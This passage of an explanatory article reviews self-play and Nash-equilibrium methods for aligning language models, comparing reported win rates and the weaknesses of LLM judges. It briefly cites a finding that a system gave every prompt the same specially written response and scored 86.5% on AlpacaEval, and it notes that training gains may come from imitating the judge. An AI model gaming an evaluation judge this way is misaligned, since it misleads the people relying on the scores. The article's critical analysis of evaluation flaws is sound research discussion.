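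Ranking the policies only by win rate against the initial model would put the reward-trained policy first, although Nash-MD beat that policy 59.8% of the time. The policy trained against the initial model as a fixed opponent lost to every policy except that model. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their approach is better than reward-based training, because the two used different learned models of preference and they hadn't fully tuned the methods.

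The comparison with 13 opponents is stronger evidence than a single average, but those opponents weren't trained to exploit the winner's weaknesses. A fuller test would train a new policy to beat the winner.

### Later language-model methods

Several later methods no longer pull the policy towards a fixed reference. According to *RSPO* (2025), which adds regularisation to self-play, most existing self-play methods for language models aim at the equilibrium of the preference model itself. One of these, SPPO, trains on each response's estimated win rate against the current policy. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes how SPPO and a related method, INPO, both use that win rate in losses based on squared errors.

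Another method is Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. In theory, the average of its policies converges to an exact Minimax Winner. The practical version samples responses, has a stronger model rate them, and trains the policy with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differ clearly. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested their own implementation on two models. They ran the experiments in 2024, once for each configuration.

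GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the responses against those of GPT-4o itself and an older GPT-4. The test reports an average win rate, corrected for length because judges often favour longer answers. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains don't show that either model approached a Minimax Winner. The rating model gives each response a score from 0 to 6, so the preferences it supplies for one prompt can't form a cycle. The theory instead requires each response's win rate against the current policy, which changes as the policy changes. Tsai and colleagues say the practical version doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees, and they test one final policy, not an average.

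The judge is another weakness, because GPT-4o also rated the training responses and wrote some of the preferred ones. Scores against GPT-4o were 6 to 10 points lower for versions that left out GPT-4o's answers, stopped replaying older pairs, or accepted only pairs where GPT-4o's answer won. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger model. Mistral's responses also became more than five times as long. In the third round, its win rate against GPT-4o kept rising while its win rate against the older GPT-4 fell slightly, but this could be noise because there was only one run.

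An unreliable judge can also damage training. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that SPPO's policies degenerate when the preference model strongly prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing. Its fix weakens those preferences and keeps the game's payoffs balanced, so training still aims at an equilibrium of the preference game. The trained model won 52.19% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 47.46% after the correction for length. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each response with a reference answer, so this too is an average win rate. A high score can reflect a weakness in the judge, since Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a system that gave every prompt the same specially written response scored 86.5% on that test after the length correction.

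Hosseini and colleagues aim at the exact Minimax Winner among the sampled responses, with no penalty for leaving a reference policy. Besides the linear programme, they test a self-play method that returns the average of its lotteries. It was faster than the programme once the comparisons were done. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each chosen response with one reference answer, in both orders. The win rates below count a draw as half a win:

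| Test | Original model | Linear programme | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Each test used 100 prompts, so the differences between the two methods are too small to interpret. On the summaries, both roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the model. The improvement over the original model is large, but it can't show whether the lottery was worth computing, because there is no need to randomise against one known reference answer. The colour simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is more informative on this point, since the preferences there are known and the correct lottery can be calculated.
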